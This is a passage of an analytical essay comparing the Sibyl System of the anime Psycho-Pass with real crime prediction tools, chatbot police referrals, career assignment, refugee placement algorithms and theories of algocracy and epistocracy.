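Chicago's police tried something closer to the Sibyl System, because they wanted to find people before a shooting. In 2013 they began a pilot with a list of 426 people whom an algorithm had rated most likely to be involved in gun violence, as shooters or victims. The algorithm relied heavily on whether people arrested alongside someone had later become homicide victims.

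Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the pilot in 2016. People on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than a matched comparison group, so the list had not protected them. But they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The evaluators thought officers had probably used the list to look for suspects after shootings. That may have solved some crimes, but it also made an arrest poor evidence that the forecast had been right.

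Three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list. Chicago had about 2.7 million people, so someone on the list was roughly 47 times as likely to be killed as the average resident. But 423 of the 426 people listed were not killed, and the other 402 victims weren't on the list.

The police department objected that RAND had studied an early version of the programme. Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people. The department stopped using the programme in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable and that arrests could count against people even without a conviction.

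### Britain's homicide research and Europe's ban

In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents it had obtained about the Homicide Prediction Project, a British Ministry of Justice study that the ministry had by then renamed "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". The ministry was testing whether police and probation data could better identify people who might kill. According to the documents, the data could include information on mental health, addiction, self-harm and past victimisation.

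Statewatch and the ministry disagree about whose data the researchers used. Statewatch said the agreement covered people without convictions, including victims. The ministry said it had used data only on people with at least one conviction, that the work was purely research, and that it would publish a report. Nothing in those documents shows the police acting on a homicide score.

Homicide is especially hard to predict because it is so rare. England and Wales have fewer than 600 a year in a population of about 60 million, or roughly one for every 100,000 people. At that rate, the imaginary scanner with 1 per cent false alarms would be right about once in every 1,000 flags. It would be right more often among people on probation, which is a good reason to limit the research to them, but killings are rare there too.

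Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. It also prohibits selling AI systems or putting them into service for that purpose.

The word "solely" narrows the ban, which does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Act's preamble also excludes systems that don't profile individuals, such as tools that look for suspicious transactions or predict where customs officers might find drugs. Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban, and the Act exempts military and national security uses entirely. Police tools that assess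 the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling are legal but classed as "high-risk", which means they require documentation and human oversight.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for such tools until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not change the ban on crime prediction.

A Crime Coefficient would be a fairly clear violation, because it rates people on their mental state and needs no facts about any crime. Real police forces have more legal leeway, because a tool that combines a profile with an old arrest arguably no longer relies solely on profiling. Much will depend on how strictly regulators interpret "solely".

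### American roads and prisons

The United States has no comparable federal ban. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams study people's financial activity and other data. The teams pass names to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

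The name came out through the case of Kyle Olson. Police in Montana stopped him, officially for an obstructed licence plate, and charged him with driving under the influence. During the case he received a document by Border Patrol agent Matthew Phelps. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes Phelps's explanation that he had seen "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* reports that a spokesperson for the border agency called the work "intelligence-informed analysis". It also reports that there are teams in the Spokane and Laredo sectors.

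Border Patrol was already monitoring millions of drivers for suspicious travel patterns, Tau and Burke (2025) found in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hatches Creepy New Plot to Target Suspicious Drivers* describes two of the cases. Alek Schott of Houston had made an overnight work trip. Deputies held him at the roadside for over an hour and searched his car thoroughly, but found nothing illegal. Police arrested another man on suspicion of money laundering, and his employer spent $20,000 clearing his name before the case collapsed.

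These stories show that false alarms harm innocent drivers, but not how common false alarms are. To work that out, outsiders would need to know how many drivers the police stopped on these tips and how many of those drivers had committed a crime. The pretext makes this harder to find out, because a driver who is told only about a licence plate doesn't know that a forecast led to the stop and so can't complain about it.

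Michigan's prisons are more open about what they are doing. The state planned to begin testing a new way of assigning prisoners to security levels at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026, using technology from the non-profit Recidiviz. A prisoner's level affects how freely they can move and what training they can get. Committees of staff used to do the screening, according to *Prisons Using AI to Predict When Incarcerated People Will Commit Future Crimes* (Wilkins, 2026). The new system will use continuously updated data, and officials expect it to predict future violence about 30 per cent better.

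It is unclear what a 30 per cent improvement means here. Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the state did not explain how it reached the figure or whether staff can override the result. If 10 out of every 100 prisoners rated dangerous used to become violent, the improvement could mean that 13 out of 100 now do. It could also mean that the system catches 30 per cent more of the violent prisoners, perhaps by flagging many more people. The classification tool may not even use AI, since the state's announcement doesn't describe it that way. The pilot is a sensible way to find out how well the tool works, if Michigan publishes the errors.

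Richard Webster reported for ProPublica and Verite News in April 2025 that a new Louisiana law barred prisoners from seeking parole unless an algorithm rated them low-risk. A nearly blind 70-year-old man lost his chance of a hearing because the algorithm rated him moderate-risk.

### When chatbot companies call the police

Companies that run AI chatbots now make forecasts of this kind about their own users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag worrying conversations, and trained staff read them in context. More serious cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and a user need not have mentioned a target, a method and a time for it to do so.

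That flexibility is understandable, because people planning violence don't always explain themselves fully to a chatbot. But it also makes the referral more like a Crime Coefficient, which doesn't specify a crime. Unlike with a Crime Coefficient, staff can read what the person wrote and see whether it was fiction.

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 such referrals between July and September, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to charges, how many it had made in earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations they came from. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate how often its referrals are right. Even with the numbers, it would be hard to tell a plot the police prevented from one that would never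 have happened.

OpenAI cited the case of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, the company's information reached Brazil through the FBI. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received only his side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies, which anyone judging what he meant would want to read.

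Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users to the police. Deputies arrested a Florida woman at home after she allegedly threatened in a chat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

In December, South Korean police traced a Claude user to Namyangju over an alleged bomb threat against Anthropic's headquarters and found no explosives, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026).

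Neither case is purely a forecast, because making a threat can itself be a crime. It is less clear whether typing a threat to a chatbot counts as threatening anyone.

The companies also miss people. OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 without telling the police, and its owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes the apology of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If OpenAI had reported every banned user to the police, it would have reported the shooter, but also many harmless people. Somebody also has to read the flagged chats, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up.

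### Reading minds from head movements

All these systems use records of what people have done, bought or written. The closest real equivalent to the Cymatic scan is Vibraimage, a Russian technology that films a person's head and converts its tiny movements into scores for aggression, stress, suspiciousness and charm. *Suspect AI* (Wright, 2020) describes its use in Japan, where ELSYS Japan sells it as Mental Checker and Defender-X. The electronics company NEC used it to vet staff at nuclear power stations, and the security firm ALSOK used it to look for suspicious people at events including the 2016 G7 summit.

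ELSYS's product closely resembles the scanning technology in Psycho-Pass. A camera can scan people without their knowledge, and the report includes a colour-coded "aura". In a brochure, ELSYS suggests using the product to learn the risk of hiring people "who might commit a crime".

When Wright tried it himself, his aggression score was 52.4, just above the normal range of 20 to 50. A director of the company told him that he was potentially a very aggressive person, though he probably didn't know it. This claim would be hard to disprove, because Wright could be potentially aggressive even if he never lost his temper.

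Wright concludes that there is no reliable evidence that the technology works, and notes that many of its proponents have commercial ties to the companies selling it. The evidence in its favour includes published studies of Russian nuclear workers and research by South Korean police and universities into its use as a lie detector. ELSYS managers also said that some Japanese psychiatrists used it to confirm diagnoses of depression. The technology has many customers, but that doesn't show that it works. The US airport security agency spent $900 million on a programme for spotting suspicious behaviour before two government reviews found it ineffective in 2013.

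High accuracy figures can also mislead. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) examined a study whose software distinguished criminals from other people by their faces with 97 per cent accuracy. The "criminal" pictures were all scanned police mugshots from one collection, while the others came from ordinary photo collections. The software could have scored just as well by recognising the scanner or the file format. Some people in the mugshots may also have been innocent, since police take them on arrest.

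Bowyer and colleagues also ask whether a face is supposed to become criminal when someone thinks of the crime, commits it or goes to prison for it. Anyone building a Cymatic scanner would face the same question, because they would need examples of criminal minds to train it on. They would have to decide whether those examples should include a man who imagined a murder but chose not to commit it.

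### The case for using scores anyway

Without a risk score, somebody has to decide whom to jail or release, and people are not very good at it. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies comparing expert judgment with statistical prediction in medicine and psychology. The statistical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in a small minority of studies.

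Risk scores can also help get people out of jail. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018, from New York City bail records, that an algorithm could cut the number of defendants in jail by up to 42 per cent without any increase in crime, which they defined to include failing to appear in court. This was a simulation, and real judges might ignore the algorithm's advice.

The evidence for COMPAS itself is less impressive. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that its predictions were right about 65 per cent of the time. Untrained people recruited online were right about 62 per cent of the time individually and 67 per cent when the researchers pooled their answers. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues showed in 2020 that people did worse when they weren't told after each guess whether it was right. Judges rarely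 get such feedback, so this finding supports using a formula, though perhaps a much simpler one than COMPAS.

A score is also easier to audit. ProPublica could count COMPAS's mistakes because the county had recorded the scores and handed them over, whereas a prison committee's hunches leave much less to count. This is a good argument for scores whose owners release them along with the outcomes, but it doesn't support Border Patrol's secret criteria or 200 police referrals with no baseline.

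### What the Sibyl System has that these lack

No real system can read minds from a distance, and Vibraimage's sellers have not shown that theirs can. Real systems also don't give everyone in a population a single score that affects work, marriage and policing. Chicago came closest in scale, with 400,000 scores, but those came from police records and weren't used to decide anyone's career.

People also usually review real scores before acting on them. A judge can disregard a COMPAS score, and OpenAI's staff read a conversation before anyone calls the police. But under Louisiana's parole rule, the rating alone can bar a prisoner from parole, much as a Dominator's trigger locks or unlocks regardless of the officer's judgment.

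Louisiana prisoners' risk scores are harder to lower than Chika Shimazu's coefficient, which fell within minutes once Tsunemori had calmed her down. Webster found that the state's algorithm relies on facts such as a prisoner's work history and age at first arrest, which good behaviour in prison cannot change.

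## Assigned careers and contented citizens

The Sibyl System also predicts what people will be good at. Most citizens never see a Dominator up close, but they all need a job, so they deal with the system mainly as a careers service.

Every graduate takes the Sibyl System's Occupational Aptitude Test, according to *Totalitarian Algorithms and Algorithmic Totalitarianism in George Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four* (Hamrouni, 2024). *Mindless happiness* lists six years of primary school and four each of middle and high school, so a child who starts at six finishes at 20, the age at which Akane Tsunemori joins the police. The system ranks graduates for individual ministries, agencies and companies. It also vets politicians, and musicians are supposed to have its approval. Official broadcasts promise a stable life that makes full use of everyone's talents, but nobody explains how the system turns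 a reading of someone's mind into a ranking.

### Advice, menus and compulsion

Career guidance can leave people with very different amounts of freedom. Advice is information that a person may ignore without penalty. A restricted menu lets the person choose, but only among options that somebody else has set. Compulsion leaves only one bearable option or punishes refusal. What happens to Tsunemori doesn't fit Hamrouni's description of the test as compulsion for everyone, with confinement or execution for people who don't comply.

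Akane Tsunemori got A rankings from 13 ministries and agencies and six companies, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Akane Tsunemori*. She was the only one of more than 500 students with an A for the Public Safety Bureau. She said she chose it because there must be something there that only she could do, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Those Capable*. Her options were restricted but numerous, and most graduates would be glad to have them.

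It is unclear whether Akane could have taken a job for which she ranked badly. If employers hire by the rankings, a low rank bars a graduate from a job rather than just advising against it. One commenter on Random Curiosity's *Those Capable* thought it very possible that the system let her choose partly because it had calculated that she would follow its advice. Even if so, that wouldn't make her choice unfree, since her friends could probably have predicted it too.

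Shusei Kagari had no such range of careers to choose from. The system flagged him in 2096, at a routine medical examination for five-year-olds, and put his chance of rehabilitation at zero. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Shusei Kagari*, he has never felt any urge to commit a crime. After 14 years in a facility, he could become an Enforcer or stay locked up for life. He technically had a choice, but he was compelled, because the people offering him the job were also responsible for how bad the alternative was. When Tsunemori tells him over a meal that she isn't sure she picked the right career, he slams his hand on the table and says she could have become anything.

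Yayoi Kunizuka was a guitarist approved by the Sibyl System until it classed her as a latent criminal. Random Curiosity notes that in confinement she kept hoping to return to her life as an approved artist, even as that became less and less likely. According to epguides.tv's *Devil's Crossroad*, she refused when the police first asked for her help. She changed her mind after Shinya Kogami, then an Inspector, gave her guitar strings that reminded her of Rina Takizaki, a musician she admired. Kunizuka became an Enforcer after finding that Takizaki, who sang in an unauthorised band called Prophecy, had joined a resistance group.

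When Kunizuka first said no, she stayed where she was, which was bad enough, but nobody executed her. Random Curiosity compares her with ordinary people, who also can't always enter the profession they want, but a guitarist who fails to find an audience can still play at home.

By the third season she seems no longer to be a latent criminal and works as a journalist, though Anime News Network's reviewer suspects the job is a cover for spying. If she did recover, she did so after years of working among colleagues, which casts some doubt on the isolation that was supposed to cure her.

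Even advice that people follow freely can hurt someone else. The system also recommends partners, and in the second episode a young man, Yamane, loses his girlfriend because the system rates another man as a better match for her. His Hue clouds, he wants revenge, and Tsunemori has to help catch him in a shopping mall.

### Does a good match serve the person?

The case for assignment is that the system knows people's abilities better than they do, and that people are happier in work that suits them. So people will be happier if the system chooses their work, and making them happier serves them. One of Tsunemori's friends makes a similar point when she remarks that happiness used to be a matter of luck.

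The claim about knowledge is fairly plausible. A 20-year-old has tried hardly any jobs, while a system that tests everybody can compare her with thousands of people who have more experience. But someone can be good at a job without benefiting from it. Tomomi Masaoka, the older Enforcer, was an excellent match for detective work and lost his freedom because of it. He tells Tsunemori that catching criminals takes much the same talent as committing crimes, and that this is why his Crime Coefficient is so high.

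Evidence from real workplaces is also less encouraging than the system's broadcasts. Kevin Hoff and colleagues pooled decades of studies in 2020 and found a correlation of only about 0.19 between job satisfaction and how well the job matched a person's interests, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. Pay, managers and colleagues matter too, and an aptitude test can't guarantee everyone a good manager. A scanner that reads minds might do better than a questionnaire about interests, but this would need to be tested.

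Even perfect knowledge would not make the argument work, because the system is placing everybody at once. Suppose there are two jobs and two graduates, Aya and Ken, and the system knows exactly how happy each would be in each job, out of 10:

| | Musician | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Aya | 9 | 7 |
| Ken | 8 | 2 |

Aya would be the happier musician. But making her the musician and Ken the accountant gives a total happiness of 11, while swapping their jobs gives 15. A system that aims at the greatest total happiness will therefore make Aya the accountant. That may be reasonable, since Ken would be miserable in that job, but it would be a lie to tell Aya that the assignment serves her.

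### The experience machine

The argument also assumes that making people feel happier is enough to serve them. Robert Nozick questioned this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain and believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we did.

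Life under the Sibyl System is mostly unlike this. Tsunemori really catches criminals, and her friends are real people, so the thought experiment doesn't show that citizens' happiness is fake. If Nozick is right, it does show that a clear Hue can't be all that is good for them. If it were, the system could give everyone drugs instead of matching them to careers. Something similar has happened in the seventh episode to the father of Rikako Oryo, the schoolgirl murderer. He was a painter, but has had so much treatment for stress that he no longer responds to anything.

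People's reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine may partly be a reluctance to change. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in it. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent wanted to stay. This somewhat weakens Nozick's argument and suggests that many people would keep the Sibyl System just because they grew up with it.

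### Rawls and the freedom to choose work

John Rawls gave a different reason for letting people choose their work. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he listed free choice of occupation from diverse opportunities among the things citizens need whatever they want from life. People form ideas about what is worth doing and later revise them, and they have little room to do either if someone else chooses their career at 20.

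Rawls thought that people with similar talent and willingness should have similar prospects, though not that everyone should get the job they want. A hospital may turn away an untrained surgeon. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that people unfairly kept out of positions can rightly complain even if they benefit from the work of those who got in. By that standard, Tsunemori's 19 A rankings might be acceptable if she could retrain for something else. Kagari's treatment is not acceptable, because nobody could know when he was five what he would be willing to do, and confinement then kept him from finding out.

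A defender of the system could reply that choosing is stressful and most people are glad to be rid of it. Tsunemori finds it stressful too. But late in the first season, in an imagined answer to Kagari after his death, she calls the ability to choose a heavy anxiety that may also be a happy thing, as Sanchez describes.

### Wanting what is allowed

Citizens who answer these criticisms by saying that they like their jobs may have come to want what they could get, as people often do. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls such desires adaptive preferences. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox is no longer frustrated, but only because he has stopped wanting the grapes, so his contentment isn't evidence of how they taste.

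Some adjustments are sensible, as when someone gives up on playing professional football and grows to love coaching. Elster worried about preferences that change without the person's awareness, only because an option is out of reach. A rough test is to make the option available again and see whether the person wants it. Japan under the Sibyl System never runs that test, because the closed borders and the ban on studying history leave most citizens with little to compare their lives with.

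Kunizuka mostly did not adapt, since she still wanted her guitar after years without one. But she hoped to be an *approved* artist again, even though Takizaki was making music without approval.

Kagari's case is harder. In one of the manga, he realises at a small office party that he belongs with his unit, and an official could cite that as proof that the placement worked. He likes his friends and cooks for them, yet he despises the Sibyl System, which left him no other life, and says he wouldn't mind seeing it destroyed. The philosopher Serene Khader has warned against assuming that people who accept bad terms no longer know what they want, and Kagari plainly does know.

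### Mindless happiness or real safety?

Filippo Cervelli argues in *Mindless happiness* that citizens have given up critical thought in exchange for stability. Cervelli borrows the historian François Hartog's term "presentism" for a condition in which the present seems endless and people no longer learn from the past or expect anything of the future. Citizens repeat their assigned roles and think only about what immediately concerns them. Urobuchi, the main writer, supports this reading, having described the setting as a "world where peace is kept by not making people think".

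The reading is persuasive about the institutions, but "mindless" seems too strong for the people. Cervelli quotes Kogami's view that citizens noticed the risks they were living with but pretended not to, to keep their sanity, and that kind of deliberate denial takes some thought. The arrangement is also hard to call a fair exchange, because nobody told citizens everything they would give up. And the first season mostly follows police officers and murderers, so viewers see little of what ordinary workers think about outside their jobs.

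A more favourable reading is that citizens get something worth having. Nakamura quotes the chief director, Motohiro, comparing this Japan to a mixture of Google and Disneyland. The streets are clean and safe, and people see a place without scanners as somewhere nobody will look after them rather than somewhere they are free. They also have plenty of freedom as consumers. Tsunemori can redecorate her flat with holograms and change her outfit in seconds, and she spends her free time in cafés and online.

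Nakamura accepts that the security is real but denies that it makes people free. The international relations theorist Ken Booth had argued that security and emancipation are inseparable, because both remove whatever stops people from doing what they would freely choose. Nakamura offers *Psycho-Pass* as a counterexample, since the system keeps its citizens safe by controlling them. This seems right. Hamrouni goes further and calls the benefits illusory, citing falling life expectancy and people who no longer know how to protect themselves. But a street with hardly any murders is safer than one with many, even if its residents would cope badly with a murderer.

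The benefits are very unevenly spread. Sanchez points out that when Tsunemori defends this society's happiness, she is defending the middle-class life she has always known, not the lives of latent criminals or of homeless people in derelict buildings.

### Placing refugees by algorithm

Governments already assign some people to places where an algorithm predicts they will find work. In January 2018, Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues published a method for placing refugees in the journal *Science*. Their program learned from past records how people of different ages, origins and education had fared in each location. It then estimated each new arrival's chance of employment in every location, combined the estimates for families, and searched for the placements that would give the highest expected employment within the available places.

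The researchers tested the program on people whom officials had already placed. They estimated that it would have raised employment from 34 to 48 per cent in the United States 90 days after arrival, and from 15 to 26 per cent in Switzerland in the third year. These gains are large, but they are a model's predictions about placements that never happened.

The often-quoted gains of 40 to 70 per cent come from the earlier back-tests, and only a field trial can show whether they are real. Switzerland's migration authority announced one in 2018, in which the algorithm would place some asylum seekers and officials would place a comparison group in the usual way. In the same year the American agency HIAS began using a similar program, Annie MOORE, whose suggestions its staff could override.

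The 2018 method did not take into account where refugees wanted to live. It counted any job as a success, whether or not the person liked it, so an engineer who quickly found work in a meat-packing plant raised the average. Some refugees, like Aya in the invented example, could also end up somewhere worse for them because placing them there raised the total. Officials had often ignored refugees' wishes before, so the algorithm didn't take a choice away from them. Refugees in the United States could also legally move afterwards, whereas the Swiss group faced much tighter restrictions.

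It is feasible to ask refugees what they want. Avidit Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller later proposed a method that follows refugees' preferences as far as possible while keeping average employment above a chosen minimum. Match'In, a German pilot program, asks people about their needs and skills before it recommends a town. The Sibyl System could learn what people want far more easily, since it already reads everyone's mind, but as Makishima complains, it leaves their wills out of the assessment.

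### What contentment can show

If most people under a regime are cheerful and have no reason to pretend, their contentment is still good evidence that the regime isn't making their daily lives wretched. A critic who thinks they are all secretly miserable needs a reason other than dislike of the regime. Widespread misery would also count heavily against a ruler who promised happiness.

But the Sibyl System affects who gets counted. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 citizens are content, and the police lock up 80 of the other 100 because their scores have gone over the limit. A survey of the 920 people who are still free would find about 98 per cent of them content, up from 90, although nobody has become happier.

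Citizens also have good reason to seem happy, and even to try to be, because they can lose their career and eventually their freedom if their Hue clouds. A 2015 video game based on the series is aptly titled *Mandatory Happiness*. Because the state punishes unhappiness, citizens' cheerfulness is much weaker evidence that they like the state.

Contentment also can't show that people would choose this life if they had alternatives, which matters if their acceptance is supposed to give the system authority. To find out, the government would have to open the borders, teach history again and let graduates ignore their rankings without penalty. Some people would still stick with the system out of habit, as De Brigard's students suggest. But if most people looked at the alternatives and kept asking the system for advice, their contentment would be much better evidence in its favour.

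## Who rules: a machine or the minds inside it

Citizens who say they are happy under the Sibyl System think a computer runs their lives. Late in the first season, a few characters discover that the system is made up of linked human brains.

### Under the tower

While riots keep most of the police busy, Shogo Makishima and the hacker Gu-sung Choe break into the Ministry of Welfare's NONA Tower. Makishima heads for the top and Choe for the basement. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Gates of Judgment*, Shusei Kagari follows Choe down and finds a staircase leading below the fourth basement floor, supposedly the lowest. When Kagari reaches the core of the system, Choe is already filming it. Choe thinks showing people the film will be enough to bring the system down, so he sees no need to destroy anything.

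Joshu Kasei, the chief of the Public Safety Bureau, then appears behind them and kills Choe with a Dominator. Choe fires at the same time, and his shot tears away her outer layers, revealing a robot. Her Dominator sets itself to paralyse Kagari, but she overrides it, switches it to the mode for drones and vehicles, and kills him too.

Upstairs, Akane Tsunemori has knocked Makishima out with a helmet and arrested him. In the next episode, Kasei visits him on the aircraft taking him away and introduces herself as Kozaburo Toma. The police had arrested Toma in the murder case that ruined Shinya Kogami's career. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Toma Profiling Book*, Toma was never convicted because Kasei absorbed him into the Sibyl System, which he preferred to dying.

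Toma explains that the core is a network of human brains, all from criminally asymptomatic people like himself and Makishima. Lost in Anime's review of the episode quotes him saying that the system has been in place for "over 50 years". That would put its start no later than the early 2060s, which fits the official guidebook's dates but not a twenty-second-century origin.

He invites Makishima to add his brain to the others. In Siddiqui's summary, Makishima answers that he would rather be a player in the game of life than an umpire. Makishima then breaks the robot's limbs with his bare hands and escapes. According to TVEpGuides' *Iron Heart*, he contacts Kogami to tell him he has escaped.

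Makishima's refusal to join Sibyl is a little surprising. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Kogami wonders whether Makishima acts out of a sense of rejection, because the system does not recognise him for who he is. Toma's offer would have ended that rejection. But Makishima wants to see what people do when they follow their own will, and as a member he would have spent his time making decisions for them.

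### The members and their reasons

Kasei's body is a shell that one brain operates at a time. Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Joshu Kasei* explains that it takes on the operator's personality, hobbies and speech, which is why Kasei, the chief of police, complains to a prisoner about how hard it is to find a copy of *Gulliver's Travels*. Several identical bodies exist, so another can soon replace one that is destroyed. A port in the headrest of her office chair connects the operator to the other brains. The wiki names only two operators, Toma and Misako Togane. Togane's son, an Enforcer in season 2, calls Kasei "mother".

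The series gives two reasons for recruiting people like Toma. They lack empathy and can therefore judge objectively, as Parvez Alam explains in an essay for Mediamatic, and they make up for the system's weaknesses.

The first reason confuses a lack of sympathy with fairness. A judge who feels nothing for anybody won't favour a friend, but he may still favour himself. Toma enjoys his position, and Game Rant quotes him telling Makishima that he feels "like a prophet right out of a myth". Real research also gives the idea little support. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser found in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010) that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. If the members are similar, their lack of empathy hasn't made their judgments more objective, and may only have made them less inclined to act on those judgments.

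The second reason sounds more sensible, since companies sometimes hire the hackers who broke into their networks. But even after this recruiting, the system still gives Makishima a score of zero. Aparisi-França argues that the system absorbs such people because it cannot fix its own flaws. This seems right, since taking Makishima's brain would have removed one exception without helping the scanners recognise the next.

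Fans often say that the system has 247 members. Game Rant attributes the number to the anime but names no episode, while Alam says only that there are more than 200. A reader's comment on Lost in Anime's review mentions "the 247" as part of that week's revelation, so the figure probably comes from the seventeenth episode. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *What Color?*, the system destroys some of its own brains at the end of the second season, so the figure can hold only for the first season at best. Game Rant also reports a count of 2,601 slots for brains in images of the core, far more than 247 members would need.

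### What kind of government this is

In his research on labour migration, the sociologist A. Aneesh used the word "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's actions. He distinguished it from a market, where prices do this, and a bureaucracy, where laws and regulations do.

Bank lending illustrates the difference between a market, a bureaucracy and an algocracy. If a borrower looks risky, a market response is to charge more interest. In a bureaucracy, a rule forbids the loan, and an employee who approves it anyway may get into trouble. In an algocracy, the button for approving the loan doesn't work. The Dominator's locked trigger is an example of algocracy because it prevents the officer from firing instead of just forbidding it.

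Danaher (2016) develops the idea in *The Threat of Algocracy*, defining an algocracy as a system of government organised around computer-programmed algorithms. The algorithms collect and arrange the data for decisions and help to process and communicate it, which structures and limits how people in the system deal with each other, with the data and with the public. People may still supervise the algorithms or contribute to the decisions. Danaher means the word to be neutral, and he accepts that algocracies and bureaucracies often overlap.

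He excludes from algocracy the case in which computers or artificial agents seize control of a government and use it to serve their own needs and interests. So a tax office that lets software choose whom to audit is partly algocratic, even though nobody there thinks the software has interests of its own.

Two other kinds of rule depend on knowledge. Technocracy is government by people with technical training, such as engineers or economists. Epistocracy is government by those held to know best, with or without training. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, uses "epistocracy" broadly. The group may know better only about some decisions or only for a while, and its superior judgment may belong to the group as a whole rather than to any one member.

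| Kind of rule | What shapes decisions | The Sibyl System as citizens see it | The Sibyl System as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucracy | Officials applying written rules | Partly, since the ministries remain | Partly, but the members can set rules aside |
| Technocracy | People with technical training | No | No, since members need no training |
| Epistocracy | People held to know best | No | Yes, by the members' own account |
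| Algocracy | Computer-programmed algorithms | Yes | Yes, for everyone outside the core |
| Rule by an autonomous AI | An artificial agent serving its own interests | No, since they think it has no interests | No, since the agent is made of people |

Citizens think they live in an algocracy that also has some ministries. This is true of the part they encounter, because computers scan them and lock or unlock the weapons that officers point at them. But the people who make the judgments form an epistocracy that citizens have never heard of.

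The retired professor Joji Saiga prefers to compare the system to a bureaucracy. According to Alam, he quotes the sociologist Max Weber and calls it a perfected bureaucrat that controls society through its command of knowledge. Weber thought an ideal official would apply the rules without hatred or passion, which resembles how Toma promotes the system. But Weber's official must also obey the rules, whereas Kasei changed the setting on her Dominator when it selected paralysis for Kagari.

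Danaher also borrows a distinction from the debate about military robots. A human is "in the loop" if the machine needs a human command, "on the loop" if it acts alone but a human can override it, and "out of the loop" if it acts without oversight. An officer with a Dominator is in the loop, since the gun does not fire itself. But these categories only describe how much control people outside the machine have over it, so they don't cover people inside the machine who check the officer.

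### Does knowing best make someone the ruler?

The members think they should rule because they judge better than anyone else. The philosopher David Estlund examined this kind of reasoning in *Democratic Authority* (2008) and other works, mainly in order to resist it. Danaher reconstructs it in four steps:

1. Some results of public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge procedures by those results.
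2. In any society, some people know better than the rest what those results are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. So decision-making is more likely to be legitimate if an elite who know best have the authority.

The first step seems right, since a city with fewer murders is better off in that respect however it makes decisions. The second is plausible for at least some questions. Epidemiologists, for example, know more about epidemics than most voters do.

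Estlund argues that expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. He answers the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to lock him in a room without cigarettes. To have the right to give orders, an expert also needs a justification that all reasonable people subject to those orders could accept. Estlund thinks no group of supposed experts could provide one, because reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

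Estlund also raises a more practical objection to John Stuart Mill's 1861 proposal to give educated people extra votes. He argues that the educated might share unnoticed biases, which could do more harm than their education does good. A critic can make this objection without knowing what the bias is. It is much easier to make against the Sibyl System, which selects its members for a known abnormality.

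Knowledge sometimes seems to bring authority. If a woman sees that a bridge has collapsed, she may block the road without holding a vote. But the drivers can see the gap for themselves, and her power over them ends when the police arrive. Sibyl's members, by contrast, have been in charge for decades and decide everything from murder cases to who becomes an accountant.

Tsunemori draws much the same distinction as Estlund when the system reveals itself to her. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Place Where Justice Is Found*, she says that she understands why it is necessary but not that it is justifiable. She then agrees to try to capture Makishima alive, on the condition that the system withdraws the order to execute Kogami if she succeeds. Bargaining with someone who has power over you is reasonable, and it doesn't concede that they ought to have that power.

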